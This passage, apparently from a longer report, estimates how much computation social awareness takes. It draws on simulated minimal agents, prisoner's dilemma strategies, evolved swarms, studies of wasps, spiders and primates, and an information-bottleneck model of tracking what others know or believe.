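The partners' relative speed also matters. In *The Effect of Timescale Dependence on Dyadic Interactions*, Severino, Winkler and Barwich slowed down or sped up the partners of three-neuron agents that had mastered the task. The agents they analysed could cope with a partner up to about ten times faster or slower. Beyond that, they treated a slow partner as a fixed object and a fast one as a shadow. A robot that reacts in a millisecond could similarly treat people as fixed objects, because human reactions take hundreds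 of milliseconds. Running such a controller on faster hardware would not help and might make the problem worse.

### Remembering one round

An agent can also respond to what another did earlier, which takes some memory. Game theorists have used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study how little memory is enough. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual scores, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always scores more within a single round, but over many rounds two cooperators do better than two defectors.

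Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament of strategies proposed by theorists. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* lists later champions, including "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that scored well and changes one that didn't. Both are memory-one strategies, which use only the outcome of the last round. Apart from its opening move, any such strategy can be described by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round.

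| What happened last round | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | An extortionate strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 | 11/13 |
| Only the opponent defected | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only the player defected | 1 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat needs no arithmetic and only one bit of memory per opponent, to store that opponent's last move. A program could play it against 1,000 opponents using 125 bytes, and would respond to each according to that opponent's own last move. This is a simple form of level 2, as long as something else tells the program which opponent it is facing. In a computer tournament the software does that, but a robot would have to recognise a face or a voice.

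*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced the family of strategies that includes the extortionate one in the table. It proved that a memory-one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. With the probabilities shown, the player's average score always exceeds 1 point by three times as much as the opponent's does. Both players get 1 point a round if the opponent always defects, but if it always cooperates, it gets 1.91 and the player gets 3.73. An opponent that keeps adjusting its play to raise its own score will therefore end up cooperating fully, and the player gains most of the benefit.

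Press and Dyson concluded that only a player with a theory of mind about the opponent can do better. Such a player can recognize that the opponent is demanding an unfair share and refuse to cooperate until the terms improve, although both players lose points in the meantime. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusing works only if the opponent can change its strategy, so against a fixed program the player just loses points.

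*Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) uses the term "theory of mind" more loosely, for a player that knows how its opponents behave and adapts to them. This can also take very little computing. Against one opponent with a fixed memory-one strategy, there is always a best reply that involves no chance. A player who knows how likely the opponent is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of a round therefore has only 16 replies to compare. Working out the long-run score of each takes roughly 100 operations, and a Commodore 64 could compare them all in about a tenth of a second. The player could estimate the four probabilities by counting how often the opponent cooperates after each outcome. But the calculation represents only what the opponent does, not what it knows or believes, so it falls short of levels 3 and 4.

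More memory can help a player facing several opponents. For each of 152 random pairs of memory-one opponents, Glynatsi and Knight searched for the best single strategy to use against both. A strategy that also used the opponent's first two moves, and so needed 17 probabilities, never did worse than the best memory-one strategy and often did better. The opening moves probably helped by showing which of the two opponents the player was facing.

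### Swarms and foragers

A small network can also be enough for an agent to respond to many others at once. *Evolved Collectives Combine Complex Internal Representations with Simple Outputs* (Giardini, Hardy and da Cunha, 2026) simulated swarms of 100 agents. Each agent could see the relative positions of up to nine of its nearest neighbours. A network with eight hidden neurons, which sit between the inputs and the output, turned those positions into a change of direction. Evolution rewarded agents only for staying close to their neighbours. The swarms formed many patterns, including streams, bands and round clusters, across 3,024 runs that varied the field of view, turning speed, number of neighbours and amount of random noise.

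In the more orderly swarms, the activity of the hidden neurons was more complex, but the steering was closer to a simple weighted sum of the neighbours' positions. Of these two links, only the one between order and simple steering also appeared in swarms whose networks had not evolved. These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim that simple steering causes order.

With six neighbours, the network has 113 parameters and needs about 300 operations per decision. Finding the nearest six among 99 others takes roughly 500 more. At ten decisions a second, the total is 8,000 FLOP/s, a third of what a Commodore 64 can do. A weighted sum alone would need only 24 operations per decision instead of 300, but it would not suit every pattern. *Evolving Neural Networks Reveal Emergent Collective Behavior from Minimal Agent Interactions* (2024), by the same researchers, found that nearly linear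 steering was enough for lanes but not for flocks.

The simulation gave every agent its neighbours' exact positions, which a real robot would have to detect. Processing even coarse video of 41,000 pixels a second, at one operation per pixel, would take five times as much computation as the swarm controller. For machines this simple, seeing other agents probably takes far more computation than deciding how to respond to them.

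A system can live among other agents without responding to them. In *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, Charterton, Borg and Ekárt (2026) evolved simulated foragers in a world of food and poison. Each forager carried a beacon that showed how much energy it had, so others could have learned to follow the successful ones. The researchers varied which information the foragers received across 20,000 runs. Foragers that sensed only food, poison and their own energy did best, those that also sensed beacons came second, and those that relied on beacons hardly ever succeeded.

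In the best foragers, the position of the nearest item fed directly into the movement outputs, which was enough to do well even though the item might be poison. About a tenth of the successful runs without beacons had this solution in the first generation, before any evolution had taken place. Charterton and colleagues concluded that their world was too simple to show whether social information is useful. Tests of social awareness can mislead for a similar reason, because a program that does well among other agents may be following a cue unrelated to them. Researchers can check for this by removing the other agents, or changing what they do, and seeing whether the program's behaviour changes.

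### Do these systems react without being aware?

If awareness includes telling agents from things, the tortoises and the one-neuron agents seem to react to other agents without being aware of them. A tortoise would approach a lamp on a table, and a one-neuron agent would probably circle a loudspeaker. Both belong at level 1 with automatic doors, which also respond when someone approaches.

The agents that passed the perceptual crossing test are harder to dismiss, but Merritt and colleagues found a serious weakness in one of them. They paired the agent, which had three neurons, with a decoy that could not sense anything and moved back and forth at a fixed speed over a fixed distance. For many combinations of speed and distance, the agent stayed with the decoy as if it were a partner. It seems to have learned to stay with things that move in a certain way, which in its original environment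 were nearly always partners. They tested only this one agent, so others might do better.

On the other hand, people in the same experiment could not tell a partner from a shadow by touch, and this does not mean they are unaware of other people. With so little information, any system will make mistakes. The human study *The Feeling Is Mutual* found that participants sensed the other's presence more clearly when both recognised each other, but not when only one did. Di Paolo and colleagues argue from their simulations that sensitivity to a partner can be a property of the interaction rather than of either agent. This explains well how small agents succeed, but a person who suspects a decoy can also stop, wait and try something new, which a three-neuron agent cannot do.

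Complex activity inside a system is not good evidence that it is aware of other agents. Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and Froese (2020), in *Levels of Coupling in Dyadic Interaction*, evolved three-neuron agents for the most varied neural activity possible. Some agents had live partners, some were alone and some had a "ghost", a recording that moved and made sounds but could not respond. The agents that evolved with a ghost had neural activity at least as varied as those with live partners, though they moved in less complex ways. A rich enough environment can therefore produce complex neural activity without social interaction.

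The small agents most clearly lack a record of what they have found. The agent that drifted away from a recording stored nothing to mark it as a recording, so it could not have warned anyone or acted differently the next time. To build such a record, a machine could make small random movements and check whether the other's movements depend on them. Comparing its last 50 movements with the other's current movement, at three operations per comparison and 100 times a second, would take 15,000 FLOP/s and a few hundred bytes of memory. A Commodore 64 could do this if a sensor supplied the other's movements. Over time, the comparisons would average out to zero for a fixed object, a decoy or a recording, but not for a responsive partner. This is a rough estimate, not a tested design, and the machine would still mistake its reflection in a mirror for a partner unless it also learned to ignore exact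 copies of its own movements.

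## What do animals with small brains know about one another?

Some insects and spiders keep the kind of record that the three-neuron agents lacked. A paper wasp, whose brain has about a million neurons, can recognise a rival it met a week earlier. Such animals are a good check on estimates for machines because they have to pick out other agents with their own senses, whereas programmers gave most of the simulated agents simple inputs.

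| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Compared with a honeybee |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-wasp (*Megaphragma*) | 10,000 or fewer | 1/80 or less |
| Fruit fly | 100,000 to 140,000 | 1/8 to 1/6 |
| Honeybee worker | 810,000 | 1 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 90 times |
| Rhesus macaque | about 6.4 billion | 8,000 times |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | 35,000 times |
| Human | about 86 billion | 100,000 times |

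*Arthropod spatial cognition* (Pfeffer and Wolf, 2020) is the source for the insect figures, except the higher fruit-fly figure, which comes from a 2024 map of one fly's entire brain. Researchers count a mammal's neurons by breaking the brain down into a liquid, staining the cell nuclei and counting them in small samples. The chimpanzee figure is an estimate from brain size. These counts do not convert directly into FLOP/s, because estimates of how much arithmetic one neuron does vary by several orders of magnitude.

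Micro-wasps are about as long as an amoeba, yet they fly, find mates and search for hosts for their young. In one species, only 215 of the adult's brain neurons still have a nucleus. Finding a mate means responding to another agent, so even these wasps reach level 1.

### Telling living things from objects

Level 2 includes telling agents from objects, and many arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) seem able to do this. *Seeing life in the teeming world* (De Agrò, Galpayage Dona and Vallortigara, 2024) reviews the evidence. One cue is how the parts of a body move together. As a person walks, the distance between wrist and elbow stays the same, while the distance between wrist and knee changes. People can recognize a living thing from a few moving dots that mark only its joints.

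Researchers tested whether jumping spiders can tell lifelike motion from random motion by holding them in place on a treadmill and showing them two displays at once, one with dots that moved like a spider's joints and one with dots that moved at random. A jumping spider has two main eyes for seeing shapes and six others for detecting movement. When the motion-detecting eyes detect something, the spider turns to inspect it with the main pair. To the researchers' surprise, the spiders turned more often towards the random dots. In a second experiment, the researchers painted over all but one pair of the motion-detecting eyes, and the spiders turned towards the lifelike dots instead. The researchers suggest that a spider with all its eyes uncovered has already classified the lifelike display and turns to examine the one it cannot classify. That explanation is a guess, but both results show that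 the spiders could tell the displays apart.

Nobody knows what calculation the spider's brain performs. A program could do something similar by tracking 12 points, which form 66 pairs, and checking whether the distance between the points in each pair stays the same. At about six operations per pair and 30 frames a second, this takes about 12,000 FLOP/s, half of what a Commodore 64 can do. Finding the 12 points in a video image would take far more computation.

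Some animals respond to even simpler cues. One species of jumping spider that lives on sand dunes attacks worm-like shapes on a screen. If the shape has a dark spot at the leading end, the spider nearly always strikes the spot, as if it were a head. If the spot is at the trailing end, the spider strikes either end at random, and about half the spiders first look back and forth between the ends. Praying mantises attack a row of linked circles more often when one end lifts like a caterpillar's head. They attack less often when both ends lift together, even though that involves more movement.

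Some of these responses may be triggers for hunting rather than a general sense of what is alive. The dune spiders, for instance, also attacked shapes that slid along without wriggling. Other animals exploit such cues by playing dead. Worker stingless bees that are attacking a young queen will stop if she goes limp, and carry her to the colony's rubbish dump. One beetle plays dead so that ants will carry it into their nest as food, and then it eats their young. De Agrò and colleagues note that an animal can detect these cues without understanding what it means to be alive. A robot that relied on them would be cheap to build but as easy to fool as these animals.

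### Recognising individuals

*Polistes fuscatus*, a North American paper wasp, lives in colonies of a few dozen, whose members fight to establish a ranking. Nestmates share a smell, so wasps can't use it to tell one rival from another, but their facial markings vary. In 2002 the biologist Elizabeth Tibbetts changed some wasps' markings with paint, and their nestmates became more aggressive towards them than towards wasps whose paint didn't change their appearance. In 2008 she and Michael Sheehan paired wasps that had first met a week earlier and had lived among other wasps since. The paired wasps were less aggressive to each other than to strangers.

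These wasps also learn faces unusually well. According to De Agrò and colleagues, *P. fuscatus* learned to distinguish pictures of faces from its own species faster than pictures of caterpillars, geometric patterns or another wasp species. It did much worse when researchers removed the antennae from the pictures or scrambled the features, which suggests that it learns the arrangement of the whole face. Researchers have since recorded from wasps' brains and found cells that respond strongly to the front view of a wasp, and some that respond to particular markings.

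A wasp's ability to tell faces apart depends on what it sees early in life. Wasps that spent their first week alone could not do it. Those that had seen a neighbour through a clear wall, or their own reflection, did moderately well, but those that had seen only photographs did about as badly as the isolated ones.

Telling individuals apart may not require a specialised circuit, however. Honeybees don't recognise one another by face, but they can learn to pick out a photograph of one human face from others for sugar water. They do no better than chance when the photographs are upside down. *Does Holistic Processing Require a Large Brain?* reports that common wasps learn the same human faces about as well as honeybees do. Human faces matter little to either insect, so general pattern learning is probably enough for the task, though the paper wasp's specialised circuit makes learning faster.

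### Can a few hundred neurons recognise a face?

Lihoreau, Latty and Chittka (2012) state in *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* that the basic circuitry for face recognition requires only a few hundred neurons. They cite a 2003 engineering paper in which Aitkenhead and McDonald describe an artificial neural network for recognising faces. That paper is evidence about software, and nobody has counted the neurons a wasp uses for the task.

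The number is plausible for an easy version of the problem. Suppose a network takes a 20-by-20-pixel picture and has 50 hidden neurons and one output for each of 30 nestmates. Counting each pixel as a neuron, it has 480 units and about 21,500 parameters. Each look takes 43,000 FLOP, which a Commodore 64 could do in just under two seconds. At one byte each, the parameters would fit in a third of its memory. At ten looks a second, the network would need 430,000 FLOP/s.

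This estimate assumes that something else has already found the face, cropped it and turned it upright. A wasp has to do all that while it and its rival are both moving. A network this small would also make mistakes when the light or the angle changed.

Ants need even less memory because they recognise colony membership instead of individuals. An ant compares the smell of any ant it meets with the smell of its own colony. Lihoreau and colleagues describe recordings which suggest that receptors on the antennae adapt to the colony's smell and filter it out, so that only strangers produce a strong signal. An ant needs the same small amount of memory whether its colony has a hundred members or a million. A machine could likewise check a badge or a password if it did not need to know which member it had met.

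### Can a wasp work out who outranks whom?

An animal that has seen Ann beat Beth and Beth beat Carol could avoid a fight by concluding that Ann would probably beat Carol. This is called transitive inference, and it would be useful to paper wasps. Science Focus' *Paper wasps capable of logical reasoning* explains that several fertile females share a nest, and that their rank affects their food, work and reproduction.

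In *Transitive inference in Polistes paper wasps*, Tibbetts, Agudelo and colleagues (2019) tested two species with colours instead of rivals. They trained the wasps on five colours, A to E, in four pairs: A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E. Each end of a box showed one colour of a pair. The end with the later letter gave the wasp an electric shock, and the other was safe. The wasps then had to choose between B and D, which they had never seen together. Each had been safe in one pair and dangerous in another, so a wasp that only remembered how often a colour came with a shock should have had no preference. The wasps preferred B, as expected if they had put all five colours in order.

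*Paper wasps capable of behavior that resembles logical reasoning* (2019) reports that honeybees had failed a test similar to the one paper wasps passed, although the two insects have about the same number of neurons. Tibbetts concluded that an animal's social life may shape its capacity for complex behaviour, and that brain size does not strictly limit it.

Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025), in *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength*, give reason to doubt that the wasps had ranked anything. They trained 211 honeybees with five odours in the same overlapping pairs. The bees sat in small tubes and extended their tongues for sugar water, so the experimenters controlled exactly how often each odour came with a reward. The five groups of bees learned the pairs in different orders, but all responded equally to B and D. They responded most to the odour that was always rewarded, least to the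 one that never was, and gave extra weight to whatever they had learned last. Their responses followed associative strength, which rises when an odour comes with a reward and falls when it does not.

The wasps, by contrast, could move about, so they partly determined their own training. A wasp might quickly learn to avoid B when the alternative was A, which was always safe, and be shocked on B for only 10 seconds. Learning to choose C over D is harder because C is dangerous in another pair, so the same wasp might be shocked on D for 20 seconds. It would then prefer B to D because B had hurt it less. Tibbetts and colleagues did not measure how long the wasps spent on each colour, so they cannot rule this out.

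But an earlier experiment counts somewhat against this explanation, because free-flying honeybees had better experiences with B than with D and still showed no preference. Giurfa and colleagues also accept that the difference between wasps and honeybees could be real. Honeybees usually visit one kind of flower at a time and may be poor at remembering several rewards at once, and nobody has tested them on the task with shocks. The wasps passed the test, but it is still unclear how.

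A larger brain does not guarantee success either. Bonin and Bshary (2023) gave 19 cleaner wrasse (*Labroides dimidiatus*), a small fish, a five-item test with food rewards. Without extensive initial training, the fish failed it.

The dispute makes little difference to how much computing power a machine would need. *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance* presents a model that makes the right choices through simple updates to each item's value, without explicit logic. A program could predict the outcome of most fights among 30 rivals by keeping one number for each, raising it after a win and lowering it after a loss. It would need only 30 bytes and a few operations per fight to track the ranking, but it would not represent anything about what the rivals know.

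### A solitary spider that seems to remember others

Animals may not need to live in groups to recognise individuals. Dahl and Cheng (2025), in *Individual recognition in a jumping spider (Phidippus regius)*, tested 36 spiders of a species that lives alone. They placed two spiders in separate containers with clear walls facing each other for seven minutes, blocked the view for three minutes, and then showed each spider either the same partner or a different one. They used a camera to record the distance between the spiders, assuming that an interested spider comes closer.

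In the first experiment, with 20 spiders in groups of four, the spiders came closer to a new partner than to one they had just seen. The difference shrank over three one-hour sessions as each spider met the same three partners repeatedly, either because the spiders remembered their partners from earlier sessions or because they were getting tired. Dahl and Cheng therefore repeated the experiment with 16 other spiders and ended it by showing each one a spider it had never met. The spiders' interest rose by more than it had for any change of partner in that session. Tiredness cannot explain this rise. The best explanation is that the spiders remembered something about their earlier partners for an hour or more.

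It is less certain what the spiders remembered. Dahl and Cheng did not identify the cue, and a spider could pass the test by remembering size or colour, which might not distinguish one individual from others in a larger group. The spiders also stayed in their own containers throughout, so silk or marks on the walls might have helped identify them. The order of trials was not random, and the experimenters knew which partner each spider was seeing, although software measured the distances. A stronger test would use more partners and swap containers between spiders.

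If the result holds, it suggests that recognising individuals can be a by-product of good general learning. Dahl and Cheng could find no clear benefit of the ability for jumping spiders, which seldom meet the same neighbour twice. But the spiders need flexible learning to hunt and find their way, and they may apply it to one another.

### Does group life require a large brain?

The social brain hypothesis holds that living in groups is so mentally demanding that it drove the evolution of large brains, especially in primates. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that among monkeys and apes, species that typically live in larger groups have a larger neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, relative to the whole brain. One explanation is that the number of relationships grows much faster than the group. Five animals form 10 pairs, but 50 form 1,225.

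Storing a fact about each pair would take only 1,225 bytes, about a fiftieth of a Commodore 64's memory. So if group life requires a large brain, the hard part must be learning those facts from what the animals do, or using them to compete and form alliances.

Wild fish provide some support for the hypothesis. Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, compared two populations of a small cichlid that shelters in empty snail shells in Lake Tanganyika. Where shells were plentiful, a fish had about six neighbours within 50 centimetres and interacted with another fish 0.83 times a minute. Where shells were scarce, it had about one neighbour, usually its mate, and interacted 0.12 times a minute. At average body weight, fish from the crowded population had brains 17.1% larger. Their telencephalon, a region involved in social decisions,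 was also larger relative to the rest of the brain.

Comparing fish of one species avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. The two populations fed at similar rates, so diet is an unlikely explanation. But with only two populations, any other difference between the sites, such as the number of predators, could explain the difference in their brains. Females were smaller than males only where shells were scarce, so the populations differed in more than their social lives. Ma and colleagues do not claim that living with other fish made the brains grow.

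African mole-rats show the opposite pattern. These rodents live in similar ways underground, but some species are solitary, while naked mole-rats form colonies of up to 295. Kverková, Bělíková and colleagues (2018) measured the brains of 11 species in *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains in eusocial African mole-rats*. The solitary species had more neurons in the forebrain, and the number of neurons in the cortex fell as group size rose. Most of the difference came from the solitary species' larger bodies, so the result doesn't show that living alone takes more intelligence. It does show that mole-rats can recognise one another, form lasting pairs and cooperate in large families without extra neurons.

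Supporters of the hypothesis could reply that mole-rats have little reason to outwit each other. In many colonies only one pair breeds, so a helper that deceived its relatives would gain nothing and harm its own family. Kverková and colleagues suggest that competition and manipulation may explain the link between social life and brain size in other animals better than cooperation does. The mole-rats fit this version of the hypothesis well, but they cannot confirm it because they lack this competitive and manipulative behaviour.

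Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish show that large brains can evolve without much social life. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species, allowing for body size and shared ancestry. Species that live on or near the seafloor, where food is richer and more varied, had larger brains than those in open water. Social species tended to have slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, though the data were compatible with no difference. The measure of social life was crude, because it only divided species into solitary and gregarious, and little is known about what squid do in their schools, but social life still can't explain the octopus's large brain.

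Social life may favour larger brains in some animals, but it does not always require them. Lihoreau and colleagues describe a comparison of 22 species of wasps, bees and their relatives, which found large mushroom bodies (the brain structures insects use for learning and memory) in both solitary and social species. These structures seem to have expanded about 90 million years before social life evolved in the group, when solitary wasps began to hunt prey to feed their young. However, Basava and colleagues cite a recent analysis that combined many studies and found a positive link between social life and cognitive ability overall, though mostly in mammals and birds.

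### Why brain size says little about the cost of one ability

Even if group size correlated perfectly with brain size, we could not infer from that how much computing power social awareness needs, because much of a brain's size depends on the body. Pfeffer and Wolf explain that a larger animal has more muscle to control and larger sense organs, so it needs more neurons for the same behaviour. Its neurons also need longer connections, which add weight. A human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a honeybee's but more than a million times the mass.

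A brain also does many jobs at once, so its total size does not show how much of it any one job uses. If recognising a face took a paper wasp 500 neurons, that would be 0.05% of its brain, too little to notice in measurements of volume. Researchers found no visible difference in the size of the brain's visual areas between wasps that learn faces and close relatives that do not. The ability probably evolved through small changes to circuits that already recognised prey and landmarks.

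Adding an ability can therefore take very little computation, but an animal with that ability also needs computation for everything else it does. Both amounts matter for a machine, because only a robot that can already see could add the ability with the smaller amount. Lihoreau and colleagues recommend counting the neurons, connections and processing steps that each behaviour needs, which few researchers have done for any social ability.

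### How far up the levels do animals go?

The paper wasps reach level 2, and the jumping spiders probably do too. None of these experiments tested level 3. A wasp that treats an old rival differently is using its own memory of a fight, and need not consider what the rival saw or remembers. The lack of level 3 results in wasps is only weak evidence that a million neurons are too few, because no one has yet given wasps a version of the hidden-food test that Hare and colleagues used with chimpanzees.

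The evidence for level 3 is much better in monkeys. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (Schwob, Bettle and colleagues, 2025) tested 40 Barbary macaques and 60 rhesus macaques living in large outdoor groups. In the knowledge task, a monkey saw a person watch a piece of fruit move into one of two boxes. The person then reached into either that box or the empty one. A monkey that expects people to act on what they have seen should look longer when the person reaches into the empty box. Other tasks tested whether monkeys followed a person's gaze and expected her to keep reaching for the same object after it moved. The two species did similarly well on each task, although rhesus macaques have much stricter rankings and fight more fiercely.

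The knowledge task alone is weak evidence that monkeys track what a person knows, because a monkey might simply expect hands to go where fruit is. To separate these explanations, a 2011 experiment by Drew Marticorena, Laurie Santos and colleagues included a condition in which the fruit moved while the person could not see it. Rhesus macaques then looked about equally long whichever box she reached into. They no longer expected her to reach for the fruit, so they had taken account of what she had seen. But they did not expect her to reach into the old location either, as they would have if they had attributed a false belief to her. Tracking which true facts another agent knows is called factive tracking, and it falls just short of level 4. Schwob and colleagues left out a false-belief test because there is currently no evidence that macaques would pass one.

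Apes may go further. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a man in an ape costume hid in one of two haystacks while another man watched. While the second man was out of sight, the costumed man moved and then ran away. When the second man came back to search, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where he had last seen the costumed man. The costumed man had already left, so the apes were not just looking at where he really was.

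Sceptics replied that the apes could have followed a simple behaviour rule, or that features of the film could have drawn their gaze. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues addressed the second objection in 2019 with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes had learned beforehand that it was opaque, and others that they could see through it. Both groups watched the same film of a man standing behind it, but only the first group looked towards the place where he would mistakenly search. The apes must have used their own experience to judge what he could see. A behaviour rule could still explain where they then looked, though that would not rule out level 4.

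The bigger doubt is about the method, because both ape experiments measured where the animals looked in anticipation, and similar measures have given inconsistent results in toddlers. Chimpanzees also failed several earlier tests in which they had to choose a container based on someone's false belief. Apes may therefore reach level 4, but this is unsettled, and no experiment has shown level 5 in any animal except humans. The number of neurons cannot fully explain this, because a three-year-old child has about as many as an adult and often still fails the Sally-Anne task.

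## How much information does it take to track what another agent knows or believes?

In a simple test with three boxes, an observer needs about 0.7 bits of information to record whether another agent knows where an item is, and about 1 bit to record where the agent thinks it is. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, derive both figures from a mathematical model of what an observer should remember about someone else if it cannot remember everything. The model offers one explanation of why monkeys seem to reach level 3, knowledge tracking, but not level 4, belief attribution.

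### The box task

An actor wants an item that is in one of several closed boxes, and an observer has to predict which box the actor will choose. Each round has three steps:

1. Someone puts the item in a random box, B. If the actor sees this, A = 1, and if not, A = 0.
2. Sometimes someone then moves the item to a new random box, which can happen to be the same one. If so, D = 1, and otherwise D = 0. The actor never sees this step.
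3. The actor chooses a box, Y.

The item's final location is S. An actor that saw nothing chooses at random. One that saw the item go into box B chooses B about 90% of the time and otherwise picks another box by mistake. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally is an actor with A = 1 and D = 1 whose marble has ended up in a different place.

The observer's input, X, consists of A, D and B. The observer compresses X into a smaller record, Z, and predicts the actor's choice from Z and S. The model doesn't count the information needed to track S, because an observer that wants the item for itself has to track S anyway. Recording B is therefore often redundant, because B and S are the same box unless the item has moved.

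### Measuring the observer's record

Quillien and Taylor-Davies limit the observer's capacity by capping the mutual information between X and Z. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. If Z were a perfect copy of X, the mutual information would be all the information in X. If Z had nothing to do with X, it would be zero. The formula is:

I(X;Z) = Σ Pr(x,z) · log₂ [ Pr(x,z) / (Pr(x) · Pr(z)) ]

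The sum covers every combination of input and record. The fraction compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance.

The best observer keeps the information that most improves its predictions, up to its capacity, C. It maximises I(Y;Z|S), the information that Z adds about the actor's choice, Y, when the observer already knows S, while keeping I(X;Z) at or below C. This is an information bottleneck problem.

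A computer searched for the best way of forming the record Z. It started with a record that kept everything, then gradually raised the penalty for storing information. Nobody programmed it to represent knowledge or belief. Quillien and Taylor-Davies counted how many states the best records had. With very little capacity, there was one state, so the observer ignored its input. With more capacity, there were two, which worked as "knows" and "does not know". With even more, the record usually gained a separate belief state for each box. With five boxes, for example, it jumped from two states to seven.

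### What a tag costs and what a belief costs

The calculation below uses the paper's definitions and main example but does not appear in the paper. There are three boxes, the actor sees the item being hidden 20% of the time, and someone moves it afterwards 5% of the time. If the observer forms its record without random errors, the mutual information equals the average information in the record. A state with probability *p* contributes *p* × log₂(1/*p*) bits to that average.

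The simplest useful record is a tag. The actor knows where the item is only if it saw the hiding and nobody moved the item afterwards, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The tag therefore takes:

0.19 × log₂(1/0.19) + 0.81 × log₂(1/0.81) = 0.455 + 0.246 ≈ 0.70 bits

The tag carries less than one bit of information because it is predictable: "does not know" is usually the right answer. The number of boxes doesn't affect this amount.

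An observer that stores beliefs has to record whether the actor saw the hiding, which takes 0.72 bits. In the 20% of rounds when the actor did see it, the observer also has to record which box, which takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits:

0.72 + 0.2 × 1.58 ≈ 1.04 bits

With 1,024 boxes, naming one takes 10 bits, so the total rises to 0.72 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.72 bits.

A third strategy takes less information than storing every belief. The observer uses the tag by default and stores a belief only when someone has moved the item without the actor seeing. It needs 0.72 bits to record whether the actor saw the hiding. In 20% of rounds it needs another 0.29 bits to record whether anyone moved the item, and in 1% of rounds it also needs to name a box. The average is 0.80 bits per round with three boxes and 0.88 with 1,024.

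| Strategy | 3 boxes | 1,024 boxes | Share of the possible improvement in prediction, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Knows" or "does not know" | 0.70 bits | 0.70 bits | 94% |
| The tag, plus a belief when the item has moved unseen | 0.80 bits | 0.88 bits | 100% |
| A belief whenever the actor saw the hiding | 1.04 bits | 2.72 bits | 100% |

The last column compares I(Y;Z|S) for each strategy with the highest value any record could reach. The tag gets most of the benefit because only one round in 150 produces a false belief. With 1,024 boxes, the paper's formula makes mistakes so common that the actor would return to the right box only 2% of the time. The model would need a more careful actor for that many boxes, but the number of bits would stay the same.

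The tag mainly helps the observer judge how confident to be. An observer with no tag that always bet on the item's real location would be right in 44% of rounds. Adding the tag would not raise that figure, because when the actor knows nothing, every box is equally likely and the real one is as good a bet as any. But the tag lets the observer separate rounds in which the bet has a 91% chance of being right from rounds in which it has a one-in-three chance. That difference matters to an animal deciding whether to go for food that a stronger rival might also want.

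These figures are averages, and a program could approach them only by compressing many records together. A tag stored separately takes a whole bit. A belief stored separately takes two bits when there are three boxes and 11 when there are 1,024, because the program must also be able to record that the actor has no belief. The earlier table of where each of ten agents last saw each of a hundred objects took 1,000 bytes. A table of tags for the same agents and objects would take 125 bytes, but the saving hardly matters in a world this small.

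### When is each strategy best?

Tracking only knowledge works best when people rarely move things unseen and the actor sees a low to moderate share of the hidings. It also compares better as the number of boxes grows, because naming a box then takes more bits. It works badly when false beliefs are common. If the actor sees 80% of hidings and someone moves the item after half of them, the tag takes 0.97 bits and provides only 38% of the possible improvement in prediction, while storing every belief takes 1.99 bits and provides all of it.

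Observers with plenty of capacity often mix the two. Quillien and Taylor-Davies describe two ways to predict an actor that saw the item being hidden. The observer can check whether the item has moved and look up the actor's belief only if it has, or it can store the belief without checking. With three boxes, the first option takes less information if the item moves in fewer than about 39% of rounds. People may use a similar mixture, because they answer questions about what someone knows at least as fast as questions about what that person believes. Questions about knowledge should take longer if people first worked out the belief and then checked it against the facts.

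Designers of artificial agents have had a similar idea. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* explains that a program that treats its partner's beliefs as correct only has to work out what the partner intends. An earlier program by the same researchers switched between simple and complex models of its partner, depending partly on how unexpected the partner's behaviour was. Such a program would use little computation on a well-informed partner, but it might detect a false belief only after the partner had acted on it, for example by going to the wrong room.

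The tag can also help an observer learn. If the observer has not seen where the item is, but knows that the actor has, the actor's choice reveals the location. Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues argue in *Knowledge before Belief* that such learning is a main purpose of representing knowledge. Quillien and Taylor-Davies found that observers optimised only to predict behaviour could also learn this way, with no further training. A robot could therefore use the same small record both to predict people and to find things it had not seen.

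### Do children and monkeys make the same mistakes?

Quillien and Taylor-Davies tested three observers on four situations. The first had no capacity and always leaned towards the item's real location. The second had a capacity of 0.5 bits, which is too little for a perfect tag, so it sometimes mistook a knowledgeable actor for an ignorant one. The third had 1 bit, which is enough for the mixed strategy but not for storing every belief.

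| Situation | The actor's likeliest choice | Observer with 0.5 bits | Observer with 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor saw the hiding, and the item stayed put | The item's box | Correct | Correct, and more confident |
| The actor saw the hiding, and the item moved to another box unseen | The old box | Almost no preference | Correct |
| The actor saw nothing | Any box | Correct | Correct |
| The actor saw the hiding, and the item left its box unseen but returned to it | The item's box | Almost no preference | Correct |

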